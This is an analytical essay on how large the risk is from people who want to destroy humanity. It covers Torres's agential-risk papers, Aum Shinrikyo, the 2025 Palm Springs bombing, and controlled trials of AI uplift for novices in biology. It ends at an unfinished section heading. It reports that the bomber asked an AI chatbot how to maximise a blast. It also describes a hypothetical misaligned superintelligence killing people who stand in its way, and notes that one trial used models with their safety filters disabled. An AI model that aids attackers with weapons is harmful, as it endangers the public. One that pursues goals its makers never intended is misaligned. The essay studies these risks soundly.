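# How large is the risk from people who would use AI and other technologies to destroy humanity?

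## Torres's argument that the people matter as much as the weapons

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human being or permanently and severely damages humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for such dangers in 2002, and a small academic field grew up around it. Researchers in the field have worried most about dual-use technologies, which can be used for both good and harm. For example, a technique that helps cure a disease may also help someone build a pathogen. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants every human dead. The danger from such actors depends on how many there are and what they can get hold of, and AI systems may be quickly changing what they can get hold of.

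The best-known early statement of this worry is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but Joy expected the dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require mainly knowledge, which a small group or even one person could have. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

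Joy's essay was mostly about the tools. Sixteen years later, the philosopher Émile P. Torres complained that the whole field still focused mainly on them. That February, in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) pointed out that Bostrom's founding paper sorted risks in several ways but made only vague references to the malicious people who might bring them about. Torres made the full argument in August.

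### The argument of 2016

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) distinguished agents from tools. An agent is anything that can decide for itself what to do, whether or not it is biological, and a tool is a technology that could help an agent get what it wants. A tool does nothing until an agent uses it, so the danger comes from the two together, which Torres called the "agent-tool coupling". Agential risk is the part of the danger that comes from agents who might cause a global catastrophe, on purpose or by mistake. IEET (2016), the institute that published the journal, announced the paper with the example of a person with a gun to their head, who would want to know about the gun but also about whoever was holding it.

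Torres illustrates the argument with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are peaceable and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warmongers. Judging the danger by the number of weapons would wrongly rank X as the more dangerous world.

This is hard to dispute, but it proves less than it seems to, because Torres stipulates the temperament of each species. Humanity doesn't alternate between the temperaments of X and Y. Torres (2016) granted in *Who would destroy the world?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that people have changed little in 30,000 years while their technology has changed dramatically. So if the danger is growing, technology probably explains most of the growth. Torres replied that studying the agents is still useful because it suggests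 extra ways to reduce the risk.

Torres then distinguished terror, which is deliberate harm, from error, which includes misread warning systems and laboratory leaks. Torres thought that far more people could end the world by accident than would do it deliberately, and the December article includes a calculation showing how quickly the risk of accidents adds up. Suppose that 500 people, in a world of 10 billion, each have a device that would destroy civilization, and that each has a 1 percent chance per decade of setting it off by mistake. The chance that none of them does so in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that civilization is destroyed within the decade is more than 99 percent.

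Torres made up both inputs, but one can rerun the calculation for terror. For deliberate use to reach the same 99 percent, about one holder in a hundred would have to be omnicidal. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance that the 500 include even one such person is about 0.05 percent. But if all 10 billion people had the device, 10,000 of them would be omnicidal at that rate. The probability of deliberate use therefore ranges from negligible to near-certain, depending on how rare such people are and how many people have access to the device. Torres had a figure for neither.

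To work out who belongs under terror, Torres imagined a "doomsday button" within everyone's reach and asked who would press it on purpose. Because extinction would kill the person who pressed it too, that person would have to be suicidal, or at least not care about surviving, and would also have to want everyone else dead. Most of the people we think of as terrorists don't meet both conditions. Al-Qaeda wanted to change humanity, and North Korea's rulers want to stay in power. Even a suicide bomber or a kamikaze pilot dies so that some group can live. Torres remarked in December that the Irish Republican Army could not reclaim Northern Ireland by killing all of humanity.

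The conditions are looser for the other kind of existential catastrophe, which Torres called "stagnation". In stagnation, people survive but permanently lose their prospects, and an agent could cause it without wishing anyone dead. Torres's standard came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In 2016 Torres described the agents of stagnation as those whose ideology is incompatible with humanity's reaching a "posthuman" state. By that standard, a worldwide government under religious law counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies because of it.

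Torres's August list has five types of agent. One is superintelligence, an AI system with abilities well beyond any human's. Idiosyncratic actors are people with private grudges, and Torres thought this type probably had the most potential members. The examples are the two Columbine school shooters of 1999 and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who drove an armored bulldozer through buildings in his town in 2004 after a zoning dispute. Ecoterrorists would eliminate humanity, or industrial civilization, to protect the biosphere. Among religious terrorists, Torres worried about apocalyptic believers who think the world must be destroyed before God can save it. Rogue states, which were not in the February sketch, are included only because they could cause stagnation through a permanent global tyranny. The December article replaces them with negative utilitarians, who believe that morality consists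 in minimizing suffering and might therefore consider an empty world the best one.

Two things in the August paper are easy to miss. Superintelligence is on the list as an agent in its own right, and Torres agreed with the experts who called it the greatest long-term threat to human survival. It would not need to be malicious, since a machine with some indifferent goal might kill everyone because people stood in its way. Writers on AI now usually call this misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers and users did not intend, and contrast it with misuse, the harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. So the founding paper on agential risk never ranked dangerous people above dangerous machines. (It also never squared the machines with the button test, which a superintelligence could fail on both counts and still end humanity.)

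Torres searched the history of religious movements for one that had combined suicide with omnicide, and admitted finding no notable example. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult that expected a spacecraft to collect its members' souls, killed themselves but attacked no one else. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, expected its followers to survive Armageddon. Torres nonetheless thought that the ideas needed for a truly omnicidal creed already existed in the culture, and that some group might yet combine them.

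### Why Torres expected the threat to grow

Much of Torres's forecast depends on environmental decline. Torres drew on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who found that people turn to apocalyptic explanations when a crisis threatens their identity, when defeat is unthinkable, and when ordinary means offer no way out. Climate change and the loss of species would produce many such crises. Many believers would also see floods, droughts and famines as prophecy coming true, and the environmental damage might push radical environmentalists toward violence.

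Torres also argued that demography would add to the danger. The Pew Research Center projected that more than 60 percent of humanity would be Christian or Muslim by 2050, and if a fixed fraction of believers are fanatics, more believers means more fanatics. Torres expected fast technological change to unsettle people further. Torres flagged 2076, roughly the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar, because the last turn of an Islamic century, in 1979, coincided with the Iranian Revolution and the armed seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca.

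These are reasons to expect more apocalyptic believers, which is very different from expecting more people who want everyone dead, themselves included. Torres acknowledged that a more populous world also has more decent people in it. Torres was also inconsistent even about the Islamic State, the most prominent group at the time. In August Torres put it among movements that advocate "something along the lines of omnicide", but by December Torres was citing it as a group that could not use weapons of total destruction without wrecking its own plans for the Middle East.

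The inference from past killers is even weaker. Torres thought the Columbine shooters would have pressed a button that killed everyone. Asked whether James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 and demanded an end to human births, would have pressed one that sterilized everybody, Torres answered "Yes, probably". Torres also thought Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", would probably have pressed one that ended technological civilization. But these people attacked particular targets, and hatred of a school or a town council doesn't obviously extend to everyone. Torres supposed that the Columbine shooters wanted revenge on bullies and wanted to show others who was boss, but killing everyone would leave nobody to show. Heemeyer, according to residents who sympathized with him, went out of his way to avoid hurting people.

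In a note in the paper, Torres concedes that such cases may seem too anecdotal to be useful, but replies that if technology lets one person destroy the world, the statistical outliers are exactly the people to study. That seems to me a good reason for research, but it doesn't establish whether a generation contains ten such people or ten thousand.

Two 2018 papers offered somewhat better evidence, and one of them surveyed actual individuals who had voiced such wishes. *Who shapes global risk*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes both. By then Torres defined an apocalyptic agent as anyone who would press the button, and had added hostile extraterrestrials to superintelligence in the list of hypothetical types. Torres could also quote diaries and manifestos instead of guessing what a killer might have wanted. A collection of cases still doesn't show how common such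 people are, because nobody knows how many similar people left no record.

### Four aims, and Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

In a chapter for the proceedings of a Stanford conference, Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, rebuilt the scheme around what dangerous agents are trying to achieve. (The chapter dates the approach to 2018, two years too late.) Torres distinguished four aims:

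- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilization
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Aims and motives vary more or less independently. Two sects with much the same theology might have different aims, and an ecoterrorist and a school shooter might share one. Only the fourth aim makes someone an omnicidal actor, a distinction that older talk of "destroying the world" tended to blur. The conference's organizers still blurred it when they summarized Torres's talk in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*. They presented Aum's leader as a man who sought to end all human life, but then described his plan as a nuclear war that a faithful few would survive, which is the third aim.

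The organizers also called such people "agents of doom", which may cause confusion because Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on the collapse of societies, had used the phrase in 2021 for a nearly opposite group, those most responsible for creating the dangers. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies share one source, "secretive, unchecked, power". In remarks in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he named the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry as Agents of Doom. Few of their members want a catastrophe, but they accept the risk of one for profit or because a competitor would otherwise get ahead.

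Kemp asked who would bear most responsibility for a catastrophe, while Torres asked who would want one. In 2023 Torres proposed keeping both questions, which makes sense given the original coupling of actors and tools, because powerful institutions build the tools that an omnicidal actor might later use. Kemp's cases also show a gap between the categories of error and terror, since a company that sells a product it knows could be catastrophic has neither made a mistake nor set out to kill anyone.

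### After the break with longtermism

By then Torres had turned against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices, after defending it in a 2017 book. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in July 2021, cast the view as a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites. Later that year, in the *Aeon* essay *Against longtermism*, Torres called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". A second *Aeon* essay, from 2023, concerns the ethics of human extinction. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the same subject, quotes Torres's observation there that "humanity" and "extinction" each have many legitimate definitions. The case for studying omnicidal actors comes from the papers of 2016, 2018 and 2023, not from either *Aeon* essay.

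The break did change Torres's standard for deciding who is dangerous. Beard and Torres (2024), in a critical history of existential risk studies, traced the field's first phase to a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, and the definition of stagnation in *Agential Risks* clearly belongs to that phase. In 2016 Torres considered people dangerous if they would stop humanity from becoming posthuman, but now considers people dangerous if they want that to happen.

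Torres's view of superintelligence also changed. In the 2023 Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres wrote that the arguments for AI-caused extinction had once seemed "somewhat convincing" but no longer did, mainly because nobody had given a plausible account of how a machine would kill everyone. Torres rejected, among other scenarios, Bostrom's picture of microscopic factories around the globe producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets. Torres had quoted the same passage in 2016 to illustrate what a superintelligence could do. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but the same demand applies to the argument about human attackers, because the doomsday button stands in for an unspecified future technology.

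Torres now sees the threat in the ideas of the people building superintelligence rather than in superintelligence itself. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism, effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with one's time and money) and four related ideologies. Torres's 2025 Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley fear only the second, and would welcome the first or not mind it once digital beings or other posthumans had arrived. Torres called them a far greater threat than any lone attacker because they have the power to shape the future.

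Torres later applied this argument to particular companies. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, described tech leaders who see the replacement of biological humans as progress. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reported that Torres links the TESCREAL bundle to all the frontier AI companies and considers Anthropic "essentially an EA [effective altruism] company". In May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted to build tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, interpreted the statement as an attempt to calm nerves after a run of layoffs.

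Some of the people Torres quotes do make startling claims, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives. But Torres groups too many other views with this one. Torres concedes that the longtermist Toby Ord never says humanity should die out, and that others are merely indifferent to whether it survives, but argues that indifference would have the same result in practice. That is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and it is little evidence of what Ord wants. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label explains anything. An executive who looks forward to digital successors, and hopes to live among them, would fail the 2016 test for an omnicidal actor on two counts. Torres's charge against such people rests on their power and their tolerance for risk,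 which makes it similar to Kemp's.

*A Tale of Two Extinctions* still uses the button, and applies it to efilists, adherents of a small movement that believes life is so full of suffering that all life should end. Torres wrote the article a month after one of them bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and judged that efilists would press the button without hesitation. The evidence for that is a few recorded remarks by advocates. Torres also finally gave a number, perhaps a few hundred people in total.

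## The record of people and groups who wanted to destroy humanity

Torres's figure of a few hundred was a guess. The nearest thing to a count is Torres's 2018 survey of individuals with omnicidal, genocidal, anti-civilizational or apocalyptic desires, which includes many who would not kill everyone even if they could.

*Who shapes global risk* gives some examples. James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, believed that a race war between white Europeans and everyone else would hasten Christ's return. The Gaia Liberation Front wants humans to go extinct for the planet's sake. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine shooters, wrote in his diaries about killing mankind.

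Not all of these people are omnicidal actors. Ellison expected white people to survive his war and win it. The Gaia Liberation Front subtitled its statement of purpose "A Modest Proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, so the statement may be partly a provocation. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), a study by two terrorism researchers, includes other people who did not clearly want everyone dead. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if millions of people would die, but that would leave billions alive. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill everyone except a few enlightened revolutionaries, who would repopulate the Earth. Harris fits best, since he wanted mankind dead and killed himself, though he wrote this wish in his diary as an angry teenager and may not have meant it.

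Such a list misses anyone who kept quiet, as the philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out in a comment on Torres's work. Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, argued in 2020 that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" also produces false positives, because groups such as the Islamic State adjust how much they talk about the apocalypse to recruit or keep members. So the list is missing real cases and probably includes false ones, both in unknown numbers. It also can't yield a rate, because there is no defined population to divide the cases by.

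### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo probably came closer than any other private group to combining apocalyptic beliefs with the means to act on them. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to start the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, a University of Maryland retrospective, describes Asahara's goals as a war between the United States and Japan and the fall of the Japanese government.

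Juergensmeyer, the sociologist on whom Torres drew, interviewed members after the subway attack, some of them in jail, and concluded that they had not wanted to annihilate humanity. They expected outside powers to start a nuclear war, and they hoped to survive it and then hold power in Japan. Prisoners have reasons to make their aims sound milder, and ordinary members may not have known everything Asahara intended. But on either account Asahara expected to survive, which someone who wanted to kill every human would not.

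The cult had as much as $1 billion in assets by some estimates, and it recruited trained scientists, including Seiichi Endo, a virologist who led the biological work. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a review from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says most writers had neglected the biological program until a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed key members, some of them on death row. The team's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), is still the main study of how the cult developed its weapons.

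*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* records that the cult tried to attack downtown Tokyo with anthrax and with botulinum toxin, and that both attempts failed. The cult did make sarin, a chemical nerve agent. On March 20, 1995, members released a hastily made batch on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Danzig attributed the difference between the biological and chemical programs to practical skill. He said at the report's launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

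Some people find this history reassuring. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's work as a complex engineering project, and that project went badly despite considerable resources. If so much money and about five years of work led to thirteen deaths on the subway, a lone misanthrope seems to have little chance of destroying humanity.

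Others see the cult's failures as a near miss. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, found that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, and a group that keeps trying may need to succeed only once. Such a group might also fail less often today, because Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a "deskilling" of biology, in which the work requires less and less training. In one annual competition, the winning student teams do genetic engineering that only experienced people in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier.

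The worried reading seems right about mass murder but is much weaker as an argument about extinction. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person, so even complete success would have meant a massacre in Tokyo rather than human extinction. Danzig's explanation also leaves open how far good instructions can replace practice, which trials of AI uplift have since tried to measure.

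### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four people and gutted the clinic, but damaged no embryos. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) quotes his wish for "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". Bartkus called himself a promortalist, someone who thinks it is better for living things to die sooner than later. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) concluded that he was really an efilist, and noted that nobody had previously linked efilism to terrorism.

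Federal authorities say Bartkus had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state whom he met in online forums for anti-natalists, who believe that people should not have children. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports the allegation that Park shipped him materials for explosives and spent about two weeks early in 2025 at his home, where the two experimented in the garage. Three days before Park arrived, according to the criminal complaint, Bartkus asked an AI chat application about explosives and how to create the most powerful blast. Park left for Poland four days after the bombing. US authorities arrested him on his return in June, and he died in federal custody later that month.

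The complaint, as Ding and colleagues describe it, doesn't establish that the chatbot's answers made the bomb more destructive. Bartkus had a supplier and a collaborator, and a YouTube channel that was apparently his showed experiments with homemade explosives. The case shows that a person who wants all life to end may turn to an AI system for help, but it is little evidence that such help makes them more able to cause harm.

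Bartkus may be the clearest example on record of an omnicidal actor in Torres's strict sense. Investigators had not said by early June whether he intended to die, but his website offered visitors a recording of "my suicide". But most of his preparations were for publicity. As Pozzoli describes, he tried to livestream the attack, wrote answers to likely questions and argued with imaginary opponents, and he said his aim was "to get people's attention". He might well have killed everyone if he had been able to, but there is no public sign that he was looking for a way to do it.

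Baumgartner groups the attack with what US officials now call nihilistic violent extremism. Much of the officials' concern is with 764, an online network whose members prey on vulnerable people, many of them minors. The FBI has more than 250 investigations related to the network. An offshoot called No Lives Matter aims for total annihilation, but much of the network's activity is exploitation, so the number of investigations isn't a measure of how many people share that aim.

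### Whether an ethical theory could supply the motive

Bartkus thought that ending life would be a kindness, an idea philosophers had discussed long before. In 1958, R. N. Smart used it to object to negative utilitarianism. If only suffering counts, then anyone who could painlessly destroy the world would have a duty to do it, because any inhabited world contains some suffering. Smart called such a person a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the duty was absurd, which he took as a reason to reject the theory. Knutsson (2019) traces the argument back to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius used it against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

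Knutsson mainly replies that the critics' own theories have a similar problem. Many of the critics are traditional utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering. Suppose this total is 100 for the present population, and someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total would be 1,000. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this person should do it. Someone who rejects negative utilitarianism for requiring omnicide therefore has to explain why killing everyone to make room for happier beings is less bad, though this doesn't make negative utilitarianism any more attractive.

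In the comment on Torres's survey, Knutsson added that such a replacement might not count as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life would continue and might flourish. A list of dangerous moral views that includes only negative utilitarianism is therefore incomplete.

Other philosophers have changed the theory. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) drops the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter, and builds a version that does not require anyone to end all life.

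Another reply is practical and may matter more here. A failed attempt at extinction would leave many people injured, bereaved or starving. Torres observed in 2016 that a negative utilitarian would therefore avoid weapons likely to leave survivors in pain, and would want one that was very likely to kill everyone. Nobody has such a weapon, so for now almost any attack that negative utilitarians could carry out would be wrong under their own theory.

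In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Bartkus came close to adopting it two years later, but his bomb hurt four people and could not have brought extinction any nearer. An ethical theory can supply a motive because it lets someone want everyone dead without hating anyone. But the people to worry about may not have thought the theory through.

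### Why terrorism scholars doubt the threat

Kallenborn and Ackerman, like Torres, begin from the fact that most terrorists want something from living people. They concede that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder to do than a group would, and a group needs a shared belief. Very few ideologies could persuade a whole group to want extinction, and many apocalyptic believers expect to survive. Someone who wants to end the world will therefore struggle to recruit anyone.

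They concluded that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They worried more about sabotage. For example, if an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a terrorist with quite ordinary abilities might wreck the mission to deflect it. But such an attack depends on another catastrophe already being on its way.

The record of biological attacks is also short. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning, but they meant only to incapacitate people temporarily, and nobody died. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period was the 2001 anthrax mailings in the United States, which killed five people. Investigators blamed a government biodefense researcher who had taken the material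 from his own laboratory.

After Aum and the anthrax letters, several public figures wrongly predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* harshly criticizes the opinion surveys that circulated at the time, and names Gary Ackerman, co-author of the skeptical 2023 paper, as one of the people who released them.

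Governments have had far better scientists and far more money than any cult. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports no evidence that any state program tried directly to develop a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. So it seems that nobody has had both the wish to destroy humanity and the ability to do it.

Torres replies that rare outliers are what matter. That is a good reply to arguments based on the typical terrorist, but the relevant outlier needs two rare traits, the desire to kill everyone and the ability to do it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million has the desire and one in 100,000 has the ability. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both, in a world of eight billion, is 0.008. If technology gave the ability to one person in a hundred, the expected number would be eight. The traits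 may not be independent, because a determined person can study to gain the ability. The scholars' doubts therefore hold up only as long as the ability stays rare, and Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves expect that technologies such as AI may lower the barriers considerably.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to happen within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Under the detailed terms, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not people who died from indirect effects.

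Pinker argued that when an extreme event has never happened, the odds are against it. He also thought that very few people are eager for senseless destruction, because otherwise every city would see bombings and sabotage daily. The lack of daily attacks is reasonable evidence about how many people want to cause havoc and can do it with ordinary means, but it is weaker evidence about a handful of people with extraordinary means, who would hardly show up in the crime figures.

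COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties within the period. The bet now depends on where the virus came from. Rees should win if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker should win if it spread naturally from animals to people. UnHerd noted after the deadline that the bet was still open, and Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, discussed whether it was time to name a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. No settlement seems to have been announced since.

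The dispute over the origin continues too. Several prominent virologists favor natural spread from animals, while Ridley has long argued that a laboratory leak is more likely. In March 2026 he lectured on the subject at the US National Institutes of Health. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, introduced the talk and declined to judge between the theories (*Transcript of Matt Ridley's lecture at NIH*).

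The outcome of Rees's bet has little bearing on the risk from omnicidal actors. The laboratory theory at issue proposes an accident, so a win for Rees would show how much damage error can do but provide no evidence about how many people want to do such damage on purpose.

### Malevolent people in power

Researchers associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, worry instead about dictators with cruel personalities. In a 2020 report, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that such dictators, including Hitler and Stalin, had caused some of the worst events in history. They wanted researchers to study the personality traits involved, learn to detect them, and find ways to keep people who have them out of power.

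The traits are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Psychologists usually measure them with questionnaires in which people rate their agreement with statements about themselves. Scores range from low to high, and no score marks the point at which someone wants to destroy humanity. Narcissists need admirers and sadists need victims, so a high score could even mean that someone is less likely to want to kill everyone.

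When someone asked on a forum whether anyone had tried to estimate the number of omnicidal actors, Althaus replied that he was "not aware of quantitative estimates", and that he was more interested in people who would make the long-term future worse if they had a lot of influence. That group is plausibly much larger. He noted that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would not have wanted to destroy the world. A dictator also has an army, a budget and scientists, so he avoids most of the difficulties that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe. Althaus said he had run a few pilot surveys on how common certain dangerous values are, such as sadism and wanting to create hell.

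Kallenborn and Ackerman's rough estimate is that there are "at least a handful" of omnicidal actors, and Torres's is a few hundred, but neither comes from a count. No systematic estimate appears to exist, and an ordinary survey could hardly produce one. If 300 of the world's eight billion people were omnicidal, a pollster would have to question about 27 million people to expect to find one. Even if only one respondent in a thousand claimed as a joke to want everyone dead, the pollster would get about 27,000 false answers for every true one.

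## Tests of whether AI gives attackers the means

People who wanted to destroy humanity seem to have lacked the means so far, but Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many people will soon be able to start a pandemic. Unlike the agents that Aum Shinrikyo tried, a virus that spreads from person to person can kill people the attacker never gets near. Esvelt (2021) testified to the US House of Representatives that, as far as anyone knew, no one had access to such a weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to gain it soon. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly.

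### Esvelt's premises and the objections to them

An attacker would need to know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic and have an infectious sample of it. Esvelt's first premise is that scientists will publish the knowledge. Some researchers try to predict which viruses could cause pandemics so that the world can prepare, and Esvelt argued in 2021 that if they succeed, the number of actors with access to such a weapon will grow at least a hundredfold. But they might not succeed, because nobody can be sure that a virus will spread among people until it does. A list of candidates would probably include many viruses that would not.

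The second premise is that the tools are getting cheaper and better. Biologists once had to get a virus from a patient or another laboratory, but can now build some viruses from a published genetic sequence. The main objection is that an attacker still has to buy supplies, and sellers can check who is ordering what.

Third, more people have the training. The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, points out that real virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules, and mocks many biosecurity scenarios as "speculative historical fiction about pathogens". Such rules are better at preventing accidents than at stopping a trusted insider, as the 2001 anthrax letters showed if investigators blamed the right man. A stronger objection is that people who want to destroy humanity may be too rare for the skilled group to include any.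 If there are 300 of them worldwide, roughly Torres's guess, and they are no more likely than anyone else to be biologists, the chance that 50,000 skilled people include even one is about 0.2 percent.

So Esvelt's tens of thousands would be a serious extinction risk only if omnicidal people are much more common than Torres thinks, or if the ability spreads far beyond trained biologists. Esvelt apparently believes both. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him for its podcast, he believes that omnicidal actors are more common than one might think and that even untrained people are finding it easier to engineer dangerous viruses.

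The fourth premise, AI tutoring, matters most because it could turn untrained people into capable ones. If a tenth of humanity became able to start a pandemic, about 30 of the 300 would be among them. The usual objection is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and may not get from text. Danzig explained Aum's failures with biology in much the same way.

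Some scientists think this objection is too reassuring. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which makes them good judges of which skills are basic but possibly worse judges of how hard beginners find them, which an experiment can measure.

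### What happened when novices tried it

The early experiments tested only written plans. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were.

By early 2025 the models had become much better at biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory troubleshooting in the experts' own specialties. This result compares a model with experts, so it doesn't directly measure what a beginner could do with the model's help.

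*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each. Novices with AI did substantially better than novices with only the internet, and on some of the tests they did better than experts. The results for the written and multiple-choice questions come from only ten people, but they go in the direction one would expect from the benchmark scores.

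The laboratory results were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which volunteers had used AI.

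The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The group also had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

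Because only nine people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The forecasters and experts surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also guessed far too high, at 12 and 27 percent.

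When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models may have helped somewhat, or not at all, but they probably didn't triple a novice's chances. Success at a task in a trial is a crude proxy for the ability to kill on a vast scale. Still, if one person in 100,000 has that ability, a 1.4-fold increase would make it about one in 70,000, which is a far smaller change than Esvelt's worry requires.

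### Why the written and laboratory results differ

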